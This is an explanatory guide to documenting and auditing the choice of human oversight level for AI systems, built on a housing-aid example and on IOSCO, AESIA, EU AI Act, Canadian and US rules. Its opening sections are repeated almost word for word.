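# How to document the choice of an AI oversight level, and how auditors test that record

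## What an oversight level is and what it means to justify one

An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide how far people will take part in what the system does. This choice is called the oversight level. Staff might approve every output before it takes effect, only have the power to stop an output, review a sample afterwards, or leave the system alone. The oversight level should state who can do what, and whether they can do it before or after an output takes effect. Regulators publish guidance on how to choose a level, and auditors check both the organisation's reasons and whether its staff do what it wrote down.

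A justification record is the written case that a given oversight level is appropriate for a given system and use. For example, a city office that hands out housing aid might buy a system that reads applications and proposes which ones to refuse. Some of those proposals will be wrong, and a wrong refusal may cause a family to lose its home. Someone at the office has to choose the oversight level, which here means how closely caseworkers will check the proposals, and record the reasons because someone else will later want to know them.

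### Four levels in one guide, three in another

The International Organisation of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a convenient scale of four oversight levels in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026. IOSCO wrote the non-binding toolkit for supervisors and meant it to cover all types of AI system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The four levels are not specific to finance and fit a housing office well enough. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, sets them out.

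Under human-in-control, the system cannot act on its own output. A person chooses whether to use it, so a caseworker would read the proposed refusal as advice and write the decision herself. Under human-in-the-loop, the system acts only if a person approves, so it sends the letter after the caseworker presses a button. Under human-on-the-loop, the system acts "unless a human disapproves", so the letter goes out if the caseworker does nothing. Under human-out-of-the-loop, the system acts without any human involvement.

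The gap between the first two looks small, since no letter leaves the office in either case without a person's decision. But writing a decision is different work from agreeing to one that is already on the screen, and it is much easier to agree without thinking. (The tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny has a name, automation bias.)

The guide on human oversight from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, instead has three levels: in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command. The guide is also non-binding, and it helps companies prepare for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The names of the levels are older than both documents. An EU expert group used them in its guidelines of April 2019, as a summary by TALP (2019), a Catalan research centre, shows.

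AESIA uses human-in-the-loop to mean that a person intervenes in every action beforehand. It usually recommends this level for high-risk uses, even where the volume of actions is high. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts fully automatically and a person reviews the action afterwards, with the power to reverse it. AESIA is reluctant to recommend this level for high-risk uses, because the damage to people's rights may be hard to undo. Human-in-command means that a person carries ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about it. AESIA wants human-in-command in every case, so it is hardly an alternative to the other two. A few lines later the guide refers to "both levels", which suggests that there are only two to choose from.

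IOSCO and AESIA agree about in-the-loop oversight but disagree about on-the-loop oversight. IOSCO treats on-the-loop as a veto, while AESIA treats it as a reversal after the fact. The difference is easiest to see if every caseworker is off sick.

| Label | Whose definition | What happens to a proposed refusal if no caseworker does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | IOSCO | Nothing; it remains advice |
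| Human-in-the-loop | IOSCO and AESIA | Nothing; it waits for approval |
| Human-on-the-loop | IOSCO | It takes effect, because nobody stopped it |
| Human-on-the-loop | AESIA | It has taken effect already, and it stands |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | IOSCO | It takes effect, and no caseworker had a part to play |

Two offices could therefore both write "we operate the system with a human on the loop" in their records and work quite differently. One holds each refusal for a day so that a caseworker can stop it, while the other sends refusals immediately and reviews them on Fridays. According to the Mondaq bulletin, IOSCO asks about human involvement to find out whether a person will detect a problem and be able to resolve it before actual harm arises. The first office might pass that test, but the second passes only if no refused family is harmed before the Friday review.

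Even the veto definition leaves a lot open, including how long the caseworker has to object. If the system generates a batch of refusals at three in the morning and the veto expires after ten minutes, the arrangement is out-of-the-loop in practice. The word "control" is also ambiguous. In IOSCO's scale, it describes a person's discretion over each output. In the introduction to AESIA's guide, "human control" has a much looser meaning, the ability to intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor its operation. Auditors use "a control" to mean any safeguard.

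A single system can also have different oversight levels for different actions. The Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter for finance, issued final guidance in October 2026 on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. That amounts to in-the-loop oversight for some actions and lighter oversight for the rest. A housing office could likewise require human approval for refusals but let the same software send reminders about missing documents on its own.

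For each kind of output, the office has to write down who can approve, stop or reverse it, by when, and what happens if that person does nothing. The labels are fine as shorthand, but they hardly matter once the office has recorded these details.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, here a software company, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the housing office. AESIA leaves the choice of level to the deployer because the right level depends on how the system is used. It makes the provider responsible for building the mechanisms that each level needs.

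Because of this division, the deployer has to find out what the provider built to know whether its chosen level is possible. If the office chooses human-in-the-loop but the software posts each refusal as soon as it generates one, nobody can approve the refusal first. AESIA therefore expects documents from both. The deployer writes one document explaining the level and another setting out the procedure that goes with it. The provider supplies manuals on the mechanisms behind the level and on how to interrupt the system. AESIA also wants a way to switch the system off immediately, whatever the level.

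The overseer is the person whom the deployer assigns to watch, approve, overturn or stop outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates and trains people. A caseworker who notices an odd refusal by chance is not overseeing in this sense. Oversight, under this definition, consists of monitoring and intervening. To intervene, a person must understand when action is needed and have the power to take it.

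Overseers also differ in what they look at. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where somebody corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, where somebody follows the system's behaviour over many cases and has it retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce rules and contracts. In the housing office, a caseworker with one file open can see that the applicant's income is wrong, but not that the system has been refusing single parents too often since spring. Someone reviewing a few months of refusals could notice that pattern. A level like human-in-the-loop describes only the caseworker's real-time oversight, so the office has to decide on systemic oversight separately.

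### The promise, the mechanism and the evidence

Suppose the office has done all this and its policy now has a sentence about human review. Another Mondaq commentary, this one on AI governance, begins with such a sentence: "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." Even if the sentence is true, a reader can't learn from it who reviews the outputs, what the reviewers see, how long they have, or whether they can reject an output without getting into trouble.

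The commentary's remedy is to separate three things that people tend to lump together as "the control". The stated control is the promise in the policy or contract. The operating control is the mechanism that fulfills the promise in daily work. The evidence of operation is the trace the mechanism leaves.

For the housing office, the promise could be that a caseworker reviews every refusal. The mechanism would be software that holds each refusal letter until a caseworker approves it, a screen that shows the applicant's documents as well as the system's conclusion, a workload that leaves time to read them, and a manager who does not treat every overturned refusal as a delay. The evidence would be timestamped approvals and rejections, and the software settings on those days.

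The mechanism is where things usually go wrong, I would guess, simply because it is the expensive part.

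## What an oversight level is and what it means to justify one

An organisation that uses an AI system has to choose an oversight level, which defines how far people take part in what the system does by stating who can do what, and whether they can do it before or after an output takes effect. Staff might approve every output before it takes effect, only have the power to stop an output, review a sample afterwards, or leave the system alone. Regulators publish guidance on how to choose a level, and auditors check both the organisation's reasons for its choice and whether its staff do what it wrote down.

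Suppose a city office that hands out housing aid buys a system that reads applications and proposes which ones to refuse. Some of those proposals will be wrong, and a family wrongly refused may lose its home. Someone at the office has to decide how closely caseworkers will check the proposals, and someone else will later want to know the reasons for that decision. The justification record is the written case that a given oversight level is appropriate for a given system and use.

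### Four levels in one guide, three in another

A convenient scale of oversight levels comes from finance. On 25 May 2026 the International Organisation of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, issued its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding, written for supervisors and meant to cover all types of AI system. The toolkit's four levels are not specific to finance and fit a housing office well enough. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, sets them out.

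Under human-in-control, the system cannot act on its output. A person chooses whether to use it, so a caseworker would read the proposed refusal as advice and then write the decision herself. Under human-in-the-loop, the system acts only if a person approves. The caseworker presses a button and the system sends the letter. Under human-on-the-loop, the system acts "unless a human disapproves", so the letter goes out if the caseworker does nothing. Under human-out-of-the-loop, the system acts without any human involvement.

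The gap between human-in-control and human-in-the-loop looks small, since no letter leaves the office in either case without a person's decision. But writing a decision is different work from agreeing to one that is already on the screen, and it is much easier to agree without thinking. (The tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny has a name, automation bias.)

The human oversight guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, instead has three levels: in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command. The guide, also non-binding, helps companies prepare for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The names of the levels are older than either document, since an EU expert group used them in its guidelines of April 2019, as summarised by TALP (2019), a Catalan research centre.

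AESIA defines human-in-the-loop as a person intervening before every action is carried out. The agency usually recommends this level for high-risk uses, even where the volume of actions is high. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts fully automatically and a person reviews each action afterwards and can reverse it. The agency has reservations about this level for high-risk uses, because the damage to people's rights may be hard to undo. Human-in-command means that a person carries ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about it. The agency wants this in every case, so it is hardly an alternative to the other two. A few lines later, the guide refers to "both levels", which also suggests that the choice is between the first two.

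IOSCO and AESIA agree about what in-the-loop means but disagree about on-the-loop. IOSCO treats on-the-loop as a veto, while AESIA treats it as a reversal after the fact. The difference is easiest to see if every caseworker is off sick.

| Level | What happens to a proposed refusal if no caseworker does anything |
|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Nothing; it remains advice |
| Human-in-the-loop | Nothing; it waits for approval |
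| Human-on-the-loop, as a veto | It takes effect, because nobody stopped it |
| Human-on-the-loop, as a reversal afterwards | It has taken effect already, and it stands |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It takes effect, and no caseworker had a part to play |

Two offices could therefore both record that "we operate the system with a human on the loop" and work quite differently. One holds each refusal for a day so that a caseworker can stop it, while the other sends refusals at once and reviews them on Fridays. According to the Mondaq bulletin, IOSCO asks about human involvement to find out whether a person will detect a problem and be able to resolve it before actual harm arises. The first office might pass that test, but the second passes only if no refused family is harmed before the Friday review.

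Even the veto definition leaves a lot open, including how long the caseworker has to object. If the system generates a batch of refusals at three in the morning and the veto expires after ten minutes, the arrangement is in practice out-of-the-loop. The word "control" is also ambiguous. In IOSCO's scale, it describes a person's discretion over each output. In the introduction to AESIA's guide, "human control" has a much looser meaning, the ability to intervene during the system's life cycle and to monitor its operation. Auditors use "a control" for any safeguard.

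A single system can also have different oversight levels for different actions. The Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter for finance, issued final guidance in October 2026 that covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. The Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. This means in-the-loop oversight for some actions and lighter oversight for the rest. A housing office could likewise require human approval for refusals but let the same software send reminders about missing documents on its own.

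For each kind of output, the office has to write down who can approve, stop or reverse it, by when, and what happens if that person does nothing. The label for an oversight level is fine as shorthand, but it hardly matters once the office has recorded these details.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

The provider supplies an AI system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Here, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the housing office. AESIA leaves the choice of level to the deployer, because the choice depends on how the system is used, and makes the provider responsible for building the mechanisms that each level needs.

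If the software posts each refusal as soon as it generates one, the office can't put a human in the loop, because there is no step at which anyone could approve the refusal. The deployer therefore has to find out what the provider built before it chooses a level. AESIA accordingly lists documents for both. The deployer writes one document explaining the level and another setting out the procedure that goes with it, while the provider supplies manuals on the mechanisms behind the level and on how to interrupt the system. Whatever the level, the agency also wants a way to switch the system off immediately.

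The overseer is the person whom the deployer assigns to watch, approve, overturn or stop outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 multidisciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates and trains people. A caseworker who happens to notice an odd refusal is not overseeing in this sense. The definition includes both monitoring and intervening. To intervene, a person must understand when action is needed and have the power to take it.

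Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where somebody corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, where somebody follows the system's behaviour over many cases and has it retrained or redesigned. They also add a compliance layer for people who enforce rules and contracts. In the housing office, a caseworker with one file open can see that the system got the applicant's income wrong, but only someone reviewing a few months of refusals could see that it has been refusing single parents too often since spring. "Human-in-the-loop" describes only the caseworker's part, so the office has to decide on systemic oversight separately.

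### The promise, the mechanism and the evidence

Suppose the office has done all this and its policy now contains a sentence about human review. Another Mondaq commentary, on AI governance, begins with such a sentence: "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." Even if that is true, readers can't learn from it who does the reviewing, what they see, how long they have, or whether they can reject an output without getting into trouble.

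The commentary proposes separating three things that people tend to lump together as "the control". The stated control is the promise in the policy or contract. The operating control is the mechanism that fulfills that promise in daily work. The evidence of operation is the trace the mechanism leaves.

For the housing office, the promise could be that a caseworker reviews every refusal. The mechanism would be software that holds each refusal letter until a caseworker approves it, a screen that shows the applicant's documents as well as the system's conclusion, a workload that leaves time to read them, and a manager who does not treat every overturned refusal as a delay. The evidence would be the timestamped approvals and rejections and the software settings in force on those days.

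An organisation can neglect the mechanism for a long time without the paperwork showing it. The Mondaq commentary describes a reviewer who can technically reject an output but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. Gaube and colleagues regard this kind of arrangement as the most critical failure of badly designed oversight, because it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means, creating an illusion of control. American bank examiners may look for the same weakness. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gave its examiners a framework that highlights whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

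Evidence can mislead. An entry in the system may show that a caseworker approved a refusal at 10:14 without showing what information she had or why she agreed. A process can be thoroughly documented and still be useless, but without documents even a careful office cannot prove, to itself or anyone else, that its caseworkers are careful.

The commentary then tests a control by eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing is directly relevant to the confusion over "on-the-loop". Approval in advance may prevent a wrong action, monitoring may detect one, and a rollback may limit its effects. Calling all of these "human review" hides which risk each mechanism can reduce.

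### The record between the policy and the logs

The justification record covers one system in one use. In it, the office gives its reasons for the oversight level, the evidence behind them, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place (the residual risk), and the name of whoever answers for the decision. Policies and operating logs are both easy to mistake for a justification. A policy is a general rule for the whole organisation, for instance that staff must review any automated decision that harms a resident. Operating logs are the data the system produces as it runs: outputs, reviews, times, overturned outputs and stops.

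A policy cannot justify the oversight level chosen for a particular system, because it was written without that system in mind. An office that copies the policy into the record repeats the requirement for review but gives no reason to think the review it chose is the right one.

Logs cannot justify an oversight level either. If they show that the caseworkers approved nearly every refusal, the system may be very good, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading. AESIA wants the system to log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. This makes every disagreement visible, but it doesn't distinguish agreement from inattention. The office has to state beforehand, in the record, what it expects the logs to show and what result would make it reconsider.

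AESIA gives an example of a justification in a case very close to that of the housing office, involving a system that proposes amounts of aid for families. The agency concludes that the system needs human-in-the-loop oversight, mainly because of the decision's impact on the family, but also because the system only makes proposals and nobody needs an instant answer. A public official therefore reviews each request individually.

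These reasons are decent and specific to this use of AI, but they only establish that somebody should approve each proposal. They give no reason to think the official would notice a wrong one, which the agency treats as a separate matter for testing and training. Gaube and colleagues measure how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a full justification has to cover both the need for the check and the ability of the people who perform it.

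The office also has to explain why it chose approval rather than a veto, which would be quicker for families waiting for an answer, and why caseworkers should not write every decision themselves. A lighter level would still leave the office with work to do. AESIA holds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the verification and governance around it must be.

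### Criterion, evidence and finding

An audit compares evidence with a criterion. The criterion is what should be the case, the evidence is the information the auditor gathers about what is the case, and the finding is the result of the comparison. If the office has a written rule that it sends no refusal letter before a caseworker approves it, that rule is the criterion. The approval and posting times in the logs are evidence. If some letters went out before they were approved, the auditor has a finding.

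Auditors have long distinguished the design of a control from its implementation and its operating effectiveness, as noted in the Mondaq commentary on governance. To test design, an auditor asks whether the oversight would meet its purpose if staff carried it out as written. To test implementation, the auditor asks whether the office has put the control in place at all, and to test operating effectiveness, whether staff carried it out as written over some period.

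The two tests can give opposite results. For example, caseworkers might approve refusals from a short summary that the system writes. If the system misread the applicant's income, the summary will repeat the error, and even a conscientious caseworker will approve the refusal. This process would pass an operating test, because everyone did what the record required, but fail a design test. In another case, the record might require caseworkers to open the full application, but the logs show that they approved refusals within seconds without opening the files. This process would fail an operating test, though its design may be sound. It makes sense to test the design first, because if the design is bad, passing an operating test shows only that staff are following an ineffective procedure.

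An auditor needs a specific claim to compare the evidence with. If an office writes only that "appropriate human oversight is in place", no log entry could contradict it. Suppose the office writes instead that a caseworker with the application open approves each refusal before the letter goes out, and that unapproved refusals stay in the queue. An auditor can then check whether this is true.

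## Which laws and standards require the record

An auditor can take some criteria from the housing office's own record, such as a rule that unapproved refusals stay in the queue, and others from laws, government directives and technical standards. A few of these external sources set the oversight level for a whole class of systems, while the rest require the organisation to justify the level it chooses.

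If a rule requires a person to make the final decision, any letter sent without a person's decision is an audit finding, whatever the office's explanation. If the rule only requires oversight that suits the risk, the auditor has to judge whether the office's argument is sound. That takes longer, and the office can dispute the result much more easily.

### Rules that fix the level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the clearest example. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal government, brought it into effect in April 2019 and has revised it since. It binds federal departments and covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgment.

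Before a department starts using such a system, it has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people its decisions affect. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, which places the system at one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. A department can't replace that human decision with a veto or a weekly review, whatever justification it records.

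The department still influences the oversight level, because its own staff answer the questionnaire and earn credit for safeguards. If they score at least 80 per cent of the points available for mitigation, the department deducts 15 per cent from the impact score. A system at 55 per cent would then drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. An auditor who only checks that the system follows the Level II rules will miss this reduction, so auditors also need to check the questionnaire answers. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can try to check the answers too.

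The EU's AI Act contains one fixed rule, in Article 14(5), for remote biometric identification, where a system identifies someone by comparing, say, a face in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

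The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A border agency can't exempt itself without pointing to such a law. But police and border work are obvious uses for this technology, so the exception could cover much of what the rule was meant to address.

The housing office is a city body, so the Canadian directive does not bind it, and Article 14(5) would apply only if the office identified people from their faces. Checking that an applicant is the person on her own identity card does not count, because the Act excludes that kind of verification. The office therefore has to argue for the oversight level it chooses for its refusals.

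### What the provider has to argue

For high-risk systems in general, Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't specify a level. Two competent people could disagree about whether a veto is enough for the housing system without either misreading the law.

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A good argument for the chosen oversight level therefore starts with the errors the provider could not remove. If the system still misreads irregular incomes after testing, for example, the provider has to show how a caseworker would catch the mistake.

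The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, such as software that holds each refusal in a queue. Or it can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many files one caseworker reviews in a day, which only the deployer can enforce. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before it sells the system.

Article 14(4) adds that overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. AESIA treats the powers to override and to stop as the ones that determine the level of oversight. That seems right about authority, but a caseworker who had every power and didn't understand the output would stop few wrong refusals.

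The provider's argument goes into the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents of that documentation, and point 2(e) requires an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed in accordance with Article 14", including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Because the assessment must cover the measures "needed", it has to explain why the approve and reject buttons are enough, rather than only describe them as a manual would.

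The auditor can compare the assessment with other documentation that Annex IV requires. Point 2(b) covers the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply. Point 2(g) covers test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. Point 3 covers the system's limitations, including its accuracy for specific groups of people. If the provider reports there that the system is less accurate for self-employed applicants, but its oversight assessment never mentions them, the auditor has reason to ask why.

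The EU AI Act lets small and medium-sized providers submit documentation in a simplified form. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to extend this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The simplified documentation still has to demonstrate that the system complies.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

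### What the deployer has to argue

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law-firm commentary, describes them as managing the risks of how an organisation uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

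The duty to follow instructions limits the deployer's choice of level more than AESIA's guide suggests. If the instructions for the housing system call for a caseworker to approve each refusal, an office that switches to a veto is no longer following them. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider indicated. The office can be stricter than the instructions or choose among the levels they allow, and it should keep a copy of the instructions with its record.

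The Omnibus relaxed the separate AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 did not change, so a general training programme may satisfy Article 4 and still leave the office unable to show that the caseworkers it assigned to oversight are competent to do it.

Deployers also have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. This minimum is much shorter than the ten years for which providers must keep their documentation. If a family challenges a refusal after a year, the provider must still have its assessment of why caseworker approval was needed, but the office may have lawfully deleted the log showing whether a caseworker approved the decision.

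Article 27 comes closest to requiring a justification record. Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The same duty applies to private organisations that provide public services, and to those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Annex III includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, so a housing office in the EU would very probably have to write an assessment.

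In the assessment, the office describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It also describes how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and has to update the assessment when anything described in it changes.

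The Omnibus made this easier to assemble. An office that already has a data protection impact assessment may cross-refer to it or copy in the relevant parts, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must develop a questionnaire template. Reusing the earlier assessment could leave a gap on oversight, because it may cover who can see an applicant's file but not whether a caseworker would notice a wrong refusal.

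Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, may also read these documents. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation they need for their work, and the authority may then request it from the deployer.

Article 27 requires the office to describe its oversight measures, but neither Article 26 nor Article 27 expressly requires it to explain why it chose approval over a veto, or to show that its caseworkers would catch errors. An office could arguably meet the description requirement by accurately describing an ineffective review.

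AESIA's guide partly fills the gap. The documents it expects on the oversight level are the last four in a list of 32: the deployer's explanation of the level (item 29) and procedure for it (item 30), and the provider's manuals (items 31 and 32). (Item 28 is a manual for a test mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs.)

Item 29 is the only document on the list that amounts to a justification record, and AESIA describes it in one sentence that sets no minimum content. AESIA presents the whole list as an aid to producing the documentation the Act requires. An auditor could cite item 29 against an office that had promised to follow the guide, but for anyone else it is only a suggestion. The guide dates from 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus, and AESIA has said it will update the guide.

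### Becoming a provider by accident, and staying high-risk

All this assumes that the office bought a finished system. If its staff set up a general-purpose chatbot to sort applications, the office could become the provider. Data Protection Report lists this among the ways an organisation can take on a provider's duties without developing anything, along with putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system. As the provider, the office would have to produce the Annex IV assessment as well as its own documents.

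The Omnibus requires the original supplier to cooperate with such an office, as the new provider, by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An office would do well to read the supplier's terms before it builds anything, because if it doesn't know the failure modes, it will struggle to say what its caseworkers should look for.

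An office also cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement exempted a system from it.

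Article 6(3) separately exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its assessment that the system qualifies before putting it on the market, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

### When the EU duties begin

These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The EU's stated reasons were that the technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14, 18 and 26.

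The date the Act starts to apply to the housing office depends on when the provider first sold the system. If the provider put that type and model on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act applies only once the design changes significantly. This exemption depends on the first unit sold, so it also covers an office that buys the same unchanged model in 2029. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

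A city could therefore run an older system for two years and eight months after the main date without having to complete an Article 27 assessment. Before citing the office under Article 26, an auditor who visits in 2028 needs to ask when the system was first sold and whether its design has changed since. Until those articles apply, the auditor can use the city's own policy or its contract with the provider as a criterion.

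The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does. In those areas, it may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which should eventually make "commensurate" somewhat more specific.

### Finished and unfinished standards

Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirement it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Without such a standard, point 7 of Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail how it met the requirement some other way.

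The first standard to get this status was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It does not extend to Article 14, so a provider cannot rely on its EN 18286 paperwork to show an auditor that its oversight measures are commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

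The draft standard prEN 18229-3 would cover human oversight. AESIA's guide refers readers to Part 1 of the series, whose title then included human oversight, but oversight now has its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body, shows that the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. There is no sign yet of a final text. The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it addresses providers more than housing offices.

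DIN sells the draft and shows only its contents page for free. The headings on that page show which questions the drafters thought a provider should answer, but not how strict the requirements are.

The oversight clauses begin with risk management. A provider first identifies risk scenarios and then addresses a clause called "Reaction timeframe". For the housing system, this most naturally means the time someone has to act between a wrong proposal and the harm it causes. Recording that time would show that the veto at three in the morning, which otherwise looks adequate, lasts only ten minutes.

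The next heading, "Selection and documentation of measures", comes closest in any of these standards to a clause on the justification record. A separate clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Some systems act too fast for anyone to step in, and the drafters apparently want providers to treat this case separately. Another clause covers overload and conflict, and a further one covers the review of oversight assignments, which suggests that naming an overseer once is not enough.

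The draft then sorts measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no separate heading for approval before every action (human-in-the-loop), the level AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses. The text may well cover this level under one of the three headings. If it doesn't, an office that uses it will have some trouble matching its record to the standard.

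The draft has clauses on the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and on "Limitations on residual risk". A provider might otherwise leave a serious defect in the software and write in the manual that caseworkers should watch for it. For biometric identification, the draft has headings on technically preventing unreviewed outputs and on the independence of reviewers. Independence matters because Article 14(5) requires two separate verifications, and a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match adds little.

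ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft from November 2025, with an enquiry that ran until 16 February 2026. It is unclear whether a final edition has followed, so anyone citing the standard should check the ISO catalogue and name the edition.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 and already in use, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines by which an organisation governs its AI. *Information technology* (iTeh Standards, 2025) describes the standard as applying to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so the housing office could adopt it directly. An organisation that adopts it must assess risks and the impact of its systems on people. It must also write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies what it included and left out. A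 justification record should explain choices in the same way, but the statement covers the whole management system, and an office could complete it without explaining the oversight level it chose for refusals.

### Rules in the United States

American instruments mostly leave the level open too. The most general is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Under its item Map 3.5, organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight in accordance with their own policies. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, since an organisation with a vague policy can comply with a vague record. But describing a review process is not enough, because the item also calls for assessing it.

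Federal agencies have firmer duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, including their access to housing. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including an AI impact assessment, training for operators and human oversight suited to the use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, but only in writing and based on a risk assessment for that system. An auditor may learn more from the waivers than from the impact assessments, because the agency has to explain in a waiver why it went without a safeguard.

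Regulations on automated decision-making from California's privacy regulator took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to that technology. The regulations cover decisions about housing, jobs, credit, education and health care, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

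California thus gives businesses an incentive to show human involvement that European businesses lack under the Commission's draft guidelines. A large landlord who can show real human review does not have to notify applicants or let them opt out, though claiming review that isn't real breaks the law. Because the landlord can use the record of human involvement as a defence, an auditor should read it with that motive in mind. (The city office is not a business, so these regulations don't apply to it.) Separate California civil rights rules, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

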